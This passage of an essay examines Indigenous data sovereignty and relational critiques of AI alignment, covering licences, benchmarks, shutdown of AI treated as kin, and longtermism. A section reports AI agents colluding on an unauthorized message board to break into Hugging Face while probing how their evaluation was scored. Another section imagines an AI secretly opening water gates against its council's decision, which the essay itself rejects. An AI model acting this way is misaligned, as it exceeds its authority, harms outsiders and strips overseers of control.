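OCAP is stricter than CARE about where the data are. A nation could satisfy CARE with recordings on a cloud company's servers if its contract were strong enough, but it would not have the possession that OCAP requires. Neither set of principles is a law, and both leave open how to treat old recordings whose speakers have died. BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, a university course page on Māori data sovereignty, partly answers this by recommending stronger governance to make up for less clearly defined consent.

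A guardianship licence turns some of these principles into terms that a user must accept. Te Hiku bases its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* on *kaitiakitanga*, the duties of a guardian or custodian (*kaitiaki*). The licence covers the data, the models derived from them and the tools that use those models. A person must apply to Te Hiku, which decides whether the intended use agrees with *tikanga*, Māori custom, whereas an open-source licence gives everyone permission in advance.

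The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* explains that Te Hiku recognizes the value of public tools and data, but many Māori lack the resources to benefit from them. If everyone may use a collection of Māori speech, the company with the most computing power can do the most with it. The Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai (2024) writes that applicants for the Papa Reo interface must sign a legally binding agreement that prohibits surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and using the interface to build collections of Māori language.

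Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains that a government design team asked Te Hiku's permission to use the licence for content derived from Māori knowledge. The team kept ordinary open licences for its other work.

Māori critics disagree about who should own the data. Te Hiku's contributors keep ownership of their recordings, according to The Spinoff. In the same article, Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, calls individual ownership of data "a very Pākehā" (New Zealand European) idea, because families and tribes hold knowledge collectively. Taiuru (2021), in *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, complains that discussions of the subject have ignored traditional Māori models of property, and proposes six licences. Under individual ownership, a speaker could allow a company to use a recording that the speaker's relatives want to keep private.

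### A company trains on recordings found online

A company could copy 500 hours of captioned Māori radio interviews from a video site, use them to train a dictation program and sell subscriptions. This example is realistic, since Chaparala and colleagues report that Whisper's training data included 1,381 hours of Māori audio and 338 hours of Hawaiian. That is over three times as much Māori speech as Te Hiku had for its early model.

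Copyright protects the recordings but not the language itself or a dialect's sounds. The copyright owner is usually the broadcaster, not the speaker or the tribe, and the company would need the owner's permission unless an exception applied. In the United States, the company would claim fair use, but courts have disagreed about when fair use covers AI training. In the European Union, a business may mine works it can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. Neither exception depends on the wishes of the speakers' people.

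Under CARE, the company should have asked those people first, accepted a refusal, and otherwise agreed on a benefit for them. It can ignore CARE without breaking a law, although a funder or customer may insist that it comply. The licence, by contrast, binds those who sign it. The result depends on where the recordings came from.

| Source of the recordings | Copyright | CARE | Guardianship licence |
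|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku, under a signed agreement | The company needs permission unless an exception applies | The community's consent and benefit | Training outside the agreed purpose is a breach of contract |
| A copy that someone else posted online | The same, though the owner may never learn of the copying | The same | The company signed nothing, so Te Hiku can't sue it for breach |
| An old recording whose copyright has expired | Anyone may copy it | The same | No effect, unless the guardian holds the only copy |

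The answer under CARE is the same in every row, but CARE has the weakest means of enforcement. The licence is strongest where the company needs something that only Te Hiku can provide. This is a good argument for OCAP's requirement of possession, since a community that keeps its recordings off the open web can refuse before anyone copies them. But doing so can also keep the recordings from the community's own members, including young people who learn the language from videos.

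### Building, setting conditions and refusing

The Māori scholar Katharina Ruckstuhl makes Whaanga's question of whether AI is a new colonizer more precise. Colonial powers treated Indigenous land as *terra nullius*, land that belonged to no one and was therefore free to take. She argues that people now treat data the same way, as *datum nullius*.

Companies that take recordings reason as settlers who took land did, consulting only their own law and finding no owner. The harm differs, because settlers removed people from the land, while a company that copies a recording leaves the original behind. The harm from copying tends to come later. A company could flood schools and phones with cheaply produced, inaccurate Māori, and learners might start to speak the way the software does.

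Those who build argue that this will happen anyway unless Indigenous people make something better. Jones told Scoop that the global companies' standards for Māori pronunciation are too low, and that the companies make their tools without proficient speakers. Mahelona told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021) that Te Hiku wants to "decolonize the digital space". The Hua Kiʻi team took seriously Audre Lorde's warning that the master's tools will never dismantle his house, but went ahead because its members felt bound to continue the work their elders had left.

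Kukutai and Taiuru want control of the data settled before anything is built, and their conditions can be demanding enough to stop a project. Many builders agree with them. *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article on Te Hiku's practice, presents Māori authority over data as a way of life informed by custom rather than a set of legal clauses. Arista helped to build the dictionary app Hua Kiʻi, yet in the same collection she asks whether computer memory will displace elders as keepers of knowledge.

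Refusal takes several forms. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who rejected an "AI Elder" refused one particular role for AI, while opposition to data centres often concerns land and consent. In January 2025, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation wrote an open letter to the premier of Alberta, objecting that the nation had not been properly consulted about Wonder Valley, a vast data centre planned in its traditional territory. Jason Carter, the Cree entrepreneur who welcomed Telus's data centres as a chance to influence algorithms, was considering a different project, so his view doesn't directly contradict Sunshine's.

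The United Nations made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. Two articles of its 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights already apply to disputes over AI. Article 31 recognizes a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, which would include many recordings. Article 32 requires states to consult in good faith to obtain a people's free and informed consent before approving projects that affect its land. But the declaration isn't a binding treaty, and governments disagree about whether a people can stop a project by withholding consent.

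A community can also accept language tools while refusing data centres. Chaparala and colleagues used about 1,000 hours of graphics processor time for all their experiments, equivalent to running one chip for six weeks, and Piper runs on an ordinary computer. But their Hawaiian experiment started from Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on a far larger scale. A nation that refuses large data centres on principle would have to decide whether it can still use models trained in them.

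## What a relational account would align AI to

A nation that owns its recordings and its servers still has to decide what its AI systems should try to achieve. AI researchers often treat a system's goals as separate from its intelligence. Lewis and colleagues think the two are connected, because a society's values influence which actions it calls intelligent.

### Intelligence as one agent's score

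Their main example is a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could handle almost any task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

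An agent, π, is anything that receives information and acts. An environment, μ, is whatever it acts in, such as a maze, a game or a market, and it gives the agent rewards in the form of numbers. The formula has these parts:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in one environment.
- K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment. It is small for a simple maze and large for a stock exchange.
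- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in that program. An environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.
- E contains every environment that a computer could reproduce and whose rewards have a finite total.

The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is its expected reward across all these environments, with simpler ones counting more. Legg and Hutter's companion paper, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), explains that the weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program.

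Lewis and colleagues credit Legg and Hutter with making intelligence depend on an agent's interactions with its surroundings. But the formula takes the agent as already formed and treats its intelligence as belonging to it alone. For Lewis and colleagues, relationships come before the agent and make its intelligence possible. For example, a navigator who finds a distant island relies on teachers, canoe builders, a crew and generations of people who watched the same stars, but on a natural reading, the formula attributes the intelligence only to the navigator.

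Legg and Hutter could answer that their definition doesn't limit what's inside an agent, so π could be the whole crew or a village. Someone would still have to decide who belongs to the crew, and would probably leave out the teachers who had died. Legg and Hutter could also answer that some environments contain other agents, so an agent that can't cooperate will lose points. But a program that reproduces a village would be extremely long, so the village would have almost no weight in the total. Lewis and colleagues don't make this argument, but it supports their objection, because the formula covers social life in principle but makes it nearly irrelevant to the score.

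The formula also takes goals as given. Each environment sets its own rewards, so an agent that empties a river for a reward of 10 scores as well as one that restores a river for a reward of 10. Legg and Hutter can fairly say that a measure of ability need not include a judgment of what is worth doing. Lewis and colleagues are more worried about engineers who build for this kind of ability and leave the values implicit. They list assumptions that such engineers make, including that the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first and that a text makes sense without its context.

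Lewis and colleagues also object to the definition's source. Legg and Hutter drew on "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1994. Besides defining intelligence, Gottfredson claimed that average IQ differs between racial groups. She had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 didn't reply. By Lewis and colleagues' account, only ten of those who signed were experts on measuring intelligence. Twenty, including Gottfredson, had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main source of funding for studies meant to prove that Black people are genetically inferior. Legg and Hutter said only that they didn't completely agree with her definition.

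This history is disturbing, but a definition's origin doesn't settle its merit. The formula contains no IQ test and ranks no human groups. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter also surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Lewis and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they say that the definition relies heavily on Gottfredson's framework. Their argument is stronger when they cite the philosopher Stephen Cave, who found that people have long used intelligence as a single scale of worth to justify colonial rule. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives every mind a single number, so there is reason to watch how people use it.

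### The case against aiming only at human flourishing

Many public statements on AI make human benefit the goal. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, for example, asks designers to aim for human well-being. In the position paper that Lewis edited, the working group complains that putting humans first goes unquestioned in this guideline and in declarations from Montreal, Toronto and the European Union. In their 2018 essay, Lewis and colleagues call the priority of human flourishing a "stubborn Enlightenment conceit".

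The essay makes two arguments. The weaker one, which is easier to accept, is that everything is connected, as Ito's own manifesto says, so people can't do well for long while their rivers and soils fail. The essay ends, "We flourish only when all of our kin flourish." Someone who cares only about humans can agree with this and just ask AI developers to look further ahead.

The other argument is that people have duties to taro, rivers and stones as relatives, for their own sake. Harm to a river would then count even if it never harmed a human. This argument does conflict with aligning AI only to human interests, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such duties exist.

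Arista writes that Hawaiians have always judged conduct by flourishing, and that what Ito calls flourishing is not new to them. She objects only to measuring it in a single party, as she does with pono.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should be aligned to human flourishing, while accepting that people disagree about what that is. It asks for AI systems that can represent several ideas of the good life and reason about the trade-offs among them, within limits that protect liberty and pluralism. Those ideas could include Hawaiian and Cree ones. But a river would then count only because some humans care about it, and would stop counting if they no longer did.

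The human-centred approach has a practical advantage, though, because people can complain, vote and correct a system that treats them badly. A river can't do this, so an AI that claims to act for it will in practice answer to whoever interprets the river's needs.

Pechawis writes that he fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" and carrying out economic and military strategies, rather than rogue machines that set out to destroy humanity. These government and corporate systems would have the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples and brought the world close to environmental collapse. They would repeat their creators' mistakes with greater consequences and less public accountability.

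Much of AI safety focuses on the risk that an AI won't do what its developers intend. In Pechawis's scenario, the AI does what they intend, so aligning AI more closely with its owner's instructions would make the outcome he fears more likely. With perfectly obedient AI, a settler government could have ended the Anishinaabe seasonal round faster, relying on fewer officials who might have refused.

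Pechawis hopes that Cree people will develop their own AI, starting with programming languages based on Cree understanding. He acknowledges that Indigenous people, who are about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of that of the United States, could build only a tiny fraction of the world's AI. The programming language would also probably make little difference to an AI's values, because today's large models get most of their values from their training text and from human feedback.

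### What would change

None of these authors has written an alignment target in technical form. Their accounts do imply at least three changes to the usual one.

- Whose good counts: developers now mostly train models on people's ratings, so other beings matter only as far as the raters think of them. A relational target would include land, water, animals and the generations to come, and someone would have to speak for them.
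- Whether gains to one party can offset losses to another: in a sum they can. A duty to a relative usually doesn't work that way. A man who neglects his grandmother can't make up for it by buying his brother a truck.
- Whether one global model can serve many places: in the 2018 essay, Lewis and colleagues write that Indigenous ways of knowing don't treat generalization as good in itself. A model that gave every valley the same advice would be suspect for that reason alone.

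### An invented water plan

In an invented example, a valley's council asks an AI system to choose between two ways of sharing water. The system scores each plan from 0 to 10 for the farms, the town and the river.

| Plan | Farms | Town | River | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

A system that maximizes the sum picks plan A. If the council adds a rule that no party may score below 3, the river's score rules out plan A, and the system picks plan B, which has the highest sum of the remaining plans. Compared with plan A, the farms lose four points, the town loses three, and the river gains four.

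The council could choose plan B without a floor by giving the river more weight. If the river's points count double, plan A scores 19 and plan B scores 20. But then a third plan that scored 10, 10 and 1 would win with 22, so a large enough harvest could still outweigh the harm to a dying river. The floor rules out such a plan no matter how large the harvest is.

Most of the dispute is now about where to set the floor. If the council sets it at 1, both plans pass and plan A wins on the sum again. If the council sets it at 6, neither passes. Farmers with loans to repay and people who fish the river will want different floors, and the council can't settle who is right by arithmetic.

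The scores matter as much as the floor. An engineer who looks only at how much water is left might give the river a 3 under plan A, so plan A passes and wins. Someone who knows where the fish spawn might give it a 1. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes one way to decide who speaks for a river. The law recognizes bodies of Indigenous leaders, in some cases with government representatives, that look after the Atrato River in Colombia and the Magpie River in Quebec according to Indigenous principles. In the invented valley, such guardians could set both the score and the floor, and the engineers could not change either. The guardians might still disagree among themselves.

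The floor rule is a rough version of a relational target, and it doesn't appear in the Hawaiian, Cree or Lakota accounts. It treats the farms, the town and the river as separate, although the farms' score of 9 may not last ten years if the river stays at 1. A plan that scores 10, 10 and 3 also satisfies the rule, even though it leaves the river barely alive. Arista's standard of balance would probably require more.

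### Research on plural and relational alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI safety closest to these concerns. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes it as accepting the diversity of human values instead of aligning AI with a single set. Pluralistic alignment responds to a known fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Developers who use this method mostly aim for average preferences, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this obscures legitimate differences between groups. According to *Culture in the Code* (2026), the "human" values in alignment are often Western.

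Researchers distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. The first presents several reasonable answers, the second adopts a perspective on request, and the third gives answers in the same proportions as a population would. In the invented valley, the first would set out the arguments for both plans, and the second would argue as a farmer or a river guardian if asked. If the guardians' people made up 5 per cent of the valley, the third would give their view about 5 per cent of the time. None of the three would choose between the plans, and the third would not count the river, because it isn't a member of any population.

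Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that all such models can still go wrong before anyone gives an opinion, because their developers have already chosen the categories. He calls this "ontological flattening". For example, a street may be a place of memory to some people and of danger to others, but a developer turns it into a "safety" score that nobody can appeal.

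One of Mushkani's examples comes from his own earlier work on images of public spaces. Participants from 30 community organizations produced 634 ideas about what makes such a space good, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, such as comfort and accessibility. People then compared 13,462 images in 37,710 pairs, and the model was trained on the majority votes. In tests, people preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons got a neutral answer. He suggests that some neutral answers expressed a real conflict or missing information, which the method did not use.

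Mushkani accepts that computers need simplified categories. He asks developers to limit how they use these categories, record their reasons and any dissent, and let the people affected appeal. He calls this procedural pluralism, meaning that people have authority over the categories as well as the answers. His cases illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is, and his paper doesn't draw on any Indigenous people's thought. Its conclusion is still close to the CARE principles, because both give people control over the process as well as a place in the data.

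Other researchers are trying to fit models to particular places. *LKValues* (2026) surveyed people in Sinhala, Tamil and English, identified 40 values that a majority of respondents endorsed, and used them to train and test models for Sri Lanka. This is more local than a global average, but it still averages within one country, so a value held only by the Vedda, the island's Indigenous people, would never reach a majority.

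Ray and Ray (2026), in *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance*, compare *kaitiakitanga* (Māori guardianship) with *hózhó* (Navajo harmony and balance). They look for common ground and for tensions with standard principles such as fairness and transparency. Common ground is useful to a regulator who needs one text, but it tends to contain what is most general in each tradition and may omit the details that guide people's actions.

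*Alignment Is Not Enough* makes the most radical claim, that training on preferences can't represent relational ethics "because relational obligations are not preferences". This is right about the usual method, in which a rater compares two answers and never sees how months of conversation change a lonely user. But it is too strong as a general claim, because raters could judge whole relationships, or developers could write down obligations as rules. Even then, the model would learn what people think about an obligation, and people sometimes wrongly think they have none.

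### Tests of models on Indigenous values

*WorldView-Bench* (2025) groups all Indigenous peoples into one "Indigenous" category and describes their worldviews as spiritual connection to nature, sustainability and ancestral tradition "across continents". OpenAI's o1 model wrote the benchmark's 175 questions, and people then checked them. A model could fit this description with warm statements about nature that reflect nothing about a particular nation's duties. Lewis and his co-authors have warned against merging Indigenous peoples in this way.

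A more detailed study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), used two psychological questionnaires to test eight models from six companies on general worldviews rather than Indigenous ones. The models' answers supported the view that people should live in harmony with nature. But on average the models scored below a sample of 5,171 adults on all four scales of one questionnaire. The gap was largest on whether the world is alive, meaning animate and intentional rather than mechanical and indifferent. Only the answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

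These models can therefore recommend care for a river while describing the world as a mechanism. For Kite, whose grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors, that description would matter at least as much as the recommendation. The mechanistic description may come from the later stages of training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The version without those stages scored within the human range on the "alive" scale, while the finished version scored below it. They also cite earlier research that found safety training makes models less likely to attribute consciousness to themselves and to other beings. Developers who train a chatbot not to claim feelings may also be training it to describe a river as lifeless. This is a guess based on little evidence, and questionnaire answers don't show how a model will act.

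A short instruction can also change the answers. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told the models they were tax accountants, their answers moved towards a human-centred view of living things. The invented valley might get worse advice about its river just because someone told the system to act as the council's accountant.

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from Igbo sources in Nigeria that native speakers had verified. They found that models could be fluent without having the cultural knowledge. Most models already lacked this knowledge when tested in English, and the gap was not much wider in Igbo. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice questions can make a model look as if it understands when it has only matched patterns.

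Better translation is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), a study of computer science teaching in Hawaiian schools, one educator found it odd that anyone would assume a teacher wanted Hawaiian-language material from a Western perspective.

Plural values also need limits. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, used one model to answer survey questions and another to judge whether the answers violated human rights. One flagged answer concerned the claim that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. People in Kenya, Zimbabwe, Jordan and Pakistan were more likely than people in New Zealand, Japan or Germany to give answers like the flagged ones.

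The judge was a language model, so it may have shared the bias being studied, and a national average for New Zealand is weak evidence about Māori. Still, a model that adopts a community's majority view can harm members of that community, as *LKValues* might. A relational target would need minimum protections for each person as well as for the river.

None of these tests measures whether a model would treat a particular nation's relatives as that nation thinks it should. People from the nation would have to write such a test and mark the answers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) moves in this direction by describing AI auditing tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi. Taiuru's framework for Māori communities, which Waatea News describes, covers more than a model's answers, including whether Māori retain authority over the knowledge the system uses.

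### Conflicting duties, scale and appropriation

In a severe drought, the invented valley may have no plan that keeps everyone above 3, in which case the floor rule can't be met. *Embracing Contradiction* cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that fundamental values sometimes can't be reconciled, and recommends using several measures side by side. Lewis and colleagues plan to study systems in which several AI agents work by consensus, but they have no rule for when consensus fails.

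Abdilla's team imagined a program that stopped at certain decisions and waited for a qualified person, which suggests an answer. The valley's system could show the council which duty each plan would break and leave the choice to the people who have to live with it. This is slow, and delay during a drought also does harm.

The 2018 essay left open whether its frameworks could scale. In their article on Abundant Intelligences, Lewis and colleagues partly answer this question by calling for many AI systems shaped by different communities, rather than one project. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that collective responsibility could be grounds for asking whether a proposed model's scale is justified, given its effect on the environment.

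Small local models would suit this approach, but many communities will want the abilities of a large one. It seems possible to use a general model for the reasoning while a local body sets minimum standards, appoints the guardians and can withdraw its consent. No source proposes this arrangement, and it would leave the company that owns the general model with a great deal of power.

A model that knows nothing about a people's values will probably serve its members badly, but training it on copied texts appropriates those values without permission. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* says that AI models' high proficiency in Māori looks like progress towards inclusion but also signals "a critical loss of sovereignty" over the language. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants in Carlson and Worrell's research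 also named the appropriation and flattening of Indigenous knowledge among the risks.

A system could avoid part of the dilemma by learning less. The valley's AI needs the river's floor and the guardians' telephone number, but not the stories that explain why the river matters. Tests call for the same caution, because a benchmark that published a nation's teachings to check whether models respect them would also give those teachings to every developer. Both conclusions are inferences, though they follow closely from the principle that communities decide how others use their knowledge.

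### Shutting down an AI held to be kin

The 2018 essay has no rule about switching off an AI relative. The nearest guidance is the 2019 workshops' theme of hardware and software sovereignty, which applies because a community doesn't control a system it can't switch off.

The rest is inference. Kinship does not give anyone a right to act without restraint. Parents stop a child who is hurting another child, and a community may confine a member who is dangerous. If an AI relative were damaging the land or other relatives, its family would have a reason to stop it, and by Arista's standard it would no longer be nourishing anyone.

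A model's owners can reverse a pause because it leaves the model's files intact, but deletion is permanent, and for a conscious machine of the kind Pechawis imagines, it might be close to killing. A sensible protocol would therefore let people pause a dangerous system immediately but require slow deliberation before they deleted it. Kite's steps for building a computer suggest that this deliberation might also include telling everyone the machine affects and taking responsibility for its materials. Requiring consultation before an emergency stop would be dangerous, and none of the three accounts calls for it.

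*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* considers appointing guardians to speak for AI systems, like those of the Atrato and Magpie rivers, and finds that the model fits AI poorly. A river's guardians have a long cultural relationship with it, but an AI system has no comparable relationship with anyone. The law would also still regard the AI as an object that cannot speak. The company that sells the system would be a bad guardian because it makes money while the system runs.

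Calling an AI kin could also make a necessary shutdown harder. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes how a companion chatbot's memory, emotional mirroring and consistent character create attachment over weeks and months. Users who already regard such a chatbot as family may defend it when its developer finds a serious fault. A relational account has to recognize that some attachments are bad for the people in them. The wariness of Pechawis's dinner guests is useful here.

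### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board and were apparently trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

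The incident makes Pechawis's lack of worry about rogue machines look less justified than it did in 2018. It doesn't refute his main fear, since the agents belonged to a powerful corporation, and a company's AI can both serve the wrong values and escape the company's control.

None of the relational accounts discusses agents that exceed their authority, so any verdict on this case is an inference. The most direct inference comes from protocol, which requires visitors to ask before entering someone else's place. By that standard, the agents wronged Hugging Face and its users by entering without asking, and would have wronged them even if OpenAI had ordered the attack. If alignment meant only following the developer's instructions, agents that obeyed such an order would count as aligned. On a relational view, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face repair as well as better safeguards.

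The agents' cooperation is a reason not to treat relationships as good in themselves. Hundreds of agents formed a kind of relationship by sharing information and working together, and they used it against an outsider, Hugging Face. They showed it neither the self-discipline nor the search for agreement that Deloria calls respect.

A relational target could also give an AI a new reason to exceed its authority. Suppose the council in the invented valley chooses plan A, but the AI that runs the water gates concludes that it has a duty to the river and opens them at night. The river benefits, but the council learns that it no longer controls its own water.

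People have sometimes broken the law for such duties. In 2019, Native Hawaiians blocked the road up Mauna Kea, which they hold sacred, to stop construction of a telescope there. An AI that learned from their example might conclude that a duty to land overrides an official decision.

A relational account should be able to explain why the two cases differ. The people on the road had a history with the mountain, acted openly, risked arrest and answered to their own communities. The AI at the gates has no such standing, and nobody made it the river's guardian. It could warn the council and the guardians that the plan breaks the floor, and refuse to carry out the plan itself. The guardians could then take the matter further, but this works only if they have real power. If the council can ignore them, an AI that respects authority will help to empty the river, as Pechawis fears.

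Limited evidence suggests that a less human-centred outlook doesn't make models more dangerous. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a 171-word instruction about mindfulness, the connectedness of all things and boundless care. The models then described the world as more alive and responded more safely to harmful requests. But the instruction comes from contemplative traditions, not from an Indigenous people, and refusing to help with a dangerous chemical is different from staying out of someone else's servers. To learn whether a relational target would keep agents within their authority, developers would have to give agents such a target and an incentive to break in.

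## Stewardship of the future as a duty to relatives

A relational alignment target would take into account people who haven't been born yet. They can't vote on a water plan or object to it, so living people have to work out what they owe future generations. The Haudenosaunee, Māori and Potawatomi thinkers discussed here start from what people receive from their relatives and have to pass on, whereas philosophers often start by asking how much a future person's welfare should weigh against a present person's.

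Rick Hill, who is Tuscarora, describes this duty in PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865*, a page about a nineteenth-century Seneca leader. He says he belongs to a community that includes the first people who walked the earth and those still to come. Each generation takes its inheritance, adds its own ideas, and has to "bundle it up and shoot it to the future". On Hill's account, the living already have an obligation to their ancestors, which they meet by passing this inheritance on to their descendants. This answers the old objection that nobody can owe anything to people who will never do anything in return.

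### Seven generations

The Haudenosaunee, also called the Iroquois, are a confederacy of the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations, which the Tuscarora later joined. People often attribute this sentence to the confederacy's constitution, the Great Law of Peace: "In every deliberation, we must consider the impact on the seventh generation." According to Indigenous Corporate Training's *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?*, marketers now use the idea to sell products such as dish soap and cars.

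The sentence isn't in the best-known English text of the law, which Parker (1916) published in *The Constitution of the Five Nations* and Murphy reprints in *About the Iroquois Constitution*. In Article 28, the council installs a new chief with a speech saying he must keep in view "not only the present but also the coming generations", including those whose faces are still beneath the ground. The speech doesn't specify how many generations. It uses the number seven for the chief's skin, which must be seven spans thick to protect him from anger and criticism. Article 57 also calls for the chiefs to legislate for future generations, again without a number.

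The National Association of Scholars' *Seventh Generation Sustainability* reports that a search for the origin of a longer version of the quotation found only one cited source, a Mr. Hollender. Jeffrey Hollender co-founded Seventh Generation, a household products company. The longer version adds "skin as thick as the bark of a pine", so somebody may have merged the two parts of the chief's speech. The association suspects the quotation is a modern myth that living Native Americans have been willing to endorse.

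That conclusion goes too far. The Haudenosaunee passed the law on orally for centuries, and one written version can't contain everything they taught. Oren Lyons, a Seneca who serves as a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, told PBS that the confederacy's founder, the Peacemaker, taught leaders to decide "on behalf of the seven generations coming". G. Peter Jemison, a Seneca faithkeeper, used the same image of unborn faces as the 1916 text. Their statements are good evidence of what Haudenosaunee people teach now, but they can't show how old the number seven is. Written sources support the duty to the unborn much more firmly than they support the number.

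The popular version also leaves out that a chief's living relatives enforce his duty to the unborn. The installation speech tells him to heed his nieces and nephews when they warn him of an error. Women of certain families hold the chiefs' titles. If a chief neglects the people's welfare and ignores three warnings, these women can have him removed and choose another.

Seven generations may not be a strict limit. *peacemaking flows* quotes Kayanesenh Paul Williams, an Onondaga lawyer, who explains that thoughts must go "downstream and around the bend in the river", beyond what anyone can see. An Anishinaabe teaching in Koognaasewin's *Mkwenim eko niizhwaaching ankoobjigananag* holds that the Anishinaabeg would survive seven generations of oppression and that today's children are the seventh. These children must reclaim their teachings so that their own descendants, seven generations on, will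 still be Anishinaabe. This teaching extends the argument that the apocalypse has already happened by giving its survivors a duty.

### Kaitiakitanga

*Kaitiakitanga* is the Māori principle of guardianship behind Te Hiku's data licences. The guardian, or *kaitiaki*, can be a person, a tribe or a spiritual being that protects a place. New Zealand's 1991 planning law defined *kaitiakitanga* as guardianship and included "the ethic of stewardship". Māori Marsden, a scholar and Anglican minister, objected to "stewardship" because a steward looks after somebody else's property. He held that Māori had no idea of owning land before Europeans arrived.

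The duty comes from *whakapapa*, or genealogy. *Time as Kinship* (Whyte, 2021) quotes an account by Andrea Tunks in which everything descends from a single ancestral source, Te Kore. The earth, Papatūānuku, and the sky, Ranginui, formed in the darkness that followed, and their descendants took charge of different parts of the natural world. People also belong to this genealogy, and Tunks adds that they can harm the climate by violating their responsibilities within it. Caring for the land is caring for family, as it is with the Hawaiian elder brother Hāloa.

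Because the relationship is with a particular place, the authority extends only to that place. A tribe is kaitiaki of its own river, and by this logic nobody can appoint themselves guardian of the whole world's future. Carrying out the duty also requires power, so a tribe that has lost control of its river still has the obligation but can do little to fulfil it. This is why the Whanganui tribes fought for so long to regain control of theirs.

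### Time as a measure of relationships

Whyte, the Potawatomi philosopher, uses "kinship" more broadly than either of these traditions. In *Time as Kinship*, it means any bond of mutual responsibility, and his main example is a mentor and a student. These bonds work only if they have qualities such as trust, consent and reciprocity, which take time to develop.

Whyte compares two ways of telling time. In linear time, people count identical units, such as the years left to cut emissions. He likens this to speed chess, in which players fall back on familiar moves and have no time to question them. In kinship time, people notice changes in relationships. Oscar Hatfield, an elder of the Siletz tribes in Oregon, recalled that eel hunters used to wait until the big black carpenter ants grew wings and flew off. The weather has changed so much that the sign no longer works. Whyte takes this failure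 to mean that the people who gathered and hunted together need to meet and reconsider their responsibilities.

Whyte's main case is wind power in the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in Mexico, where companies and the government have put up hundreds of turbines since the 1990s. The developers of one project, Mareña Renovables, planned to prevent 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some Indigenous residents objected that the developers had never properly consulted them and had threatened people who raised concerns. The project ended in 2018, largely because of the failure to consult residents properly. According to Isabel Altamirano-Jiménez, whom Whyte cites, the Indigenous farmers wanted a share of the benefits and a collective say, and didn't oppose wind power itself.

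In this case, the developers lost the whole project because they ignored relationships for the sake of speed. The case is weaker support for Whyte's general claim that kinship time would not produce such failures, because he defines kinship to include consent. Linear time also describes something real, since carbon dioxide builds up in the air year by year, whatever the state of anyone's relationships. People who tell time through kinship therefore still need linear time too.

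### Longtermism and its numbers

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger claim, that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people now face. By the far future they mean everything more than a century away. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

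1. A person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives.
2. The far future could contain vastly more people than the present. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, around 100 trillion people are still to come.
3. Some actions now can predictably improve that future, for example by making extinction slightly less likely.
4. The expected benefits of those actions are therefore much larger than the benefits of the best actions for people alive today.

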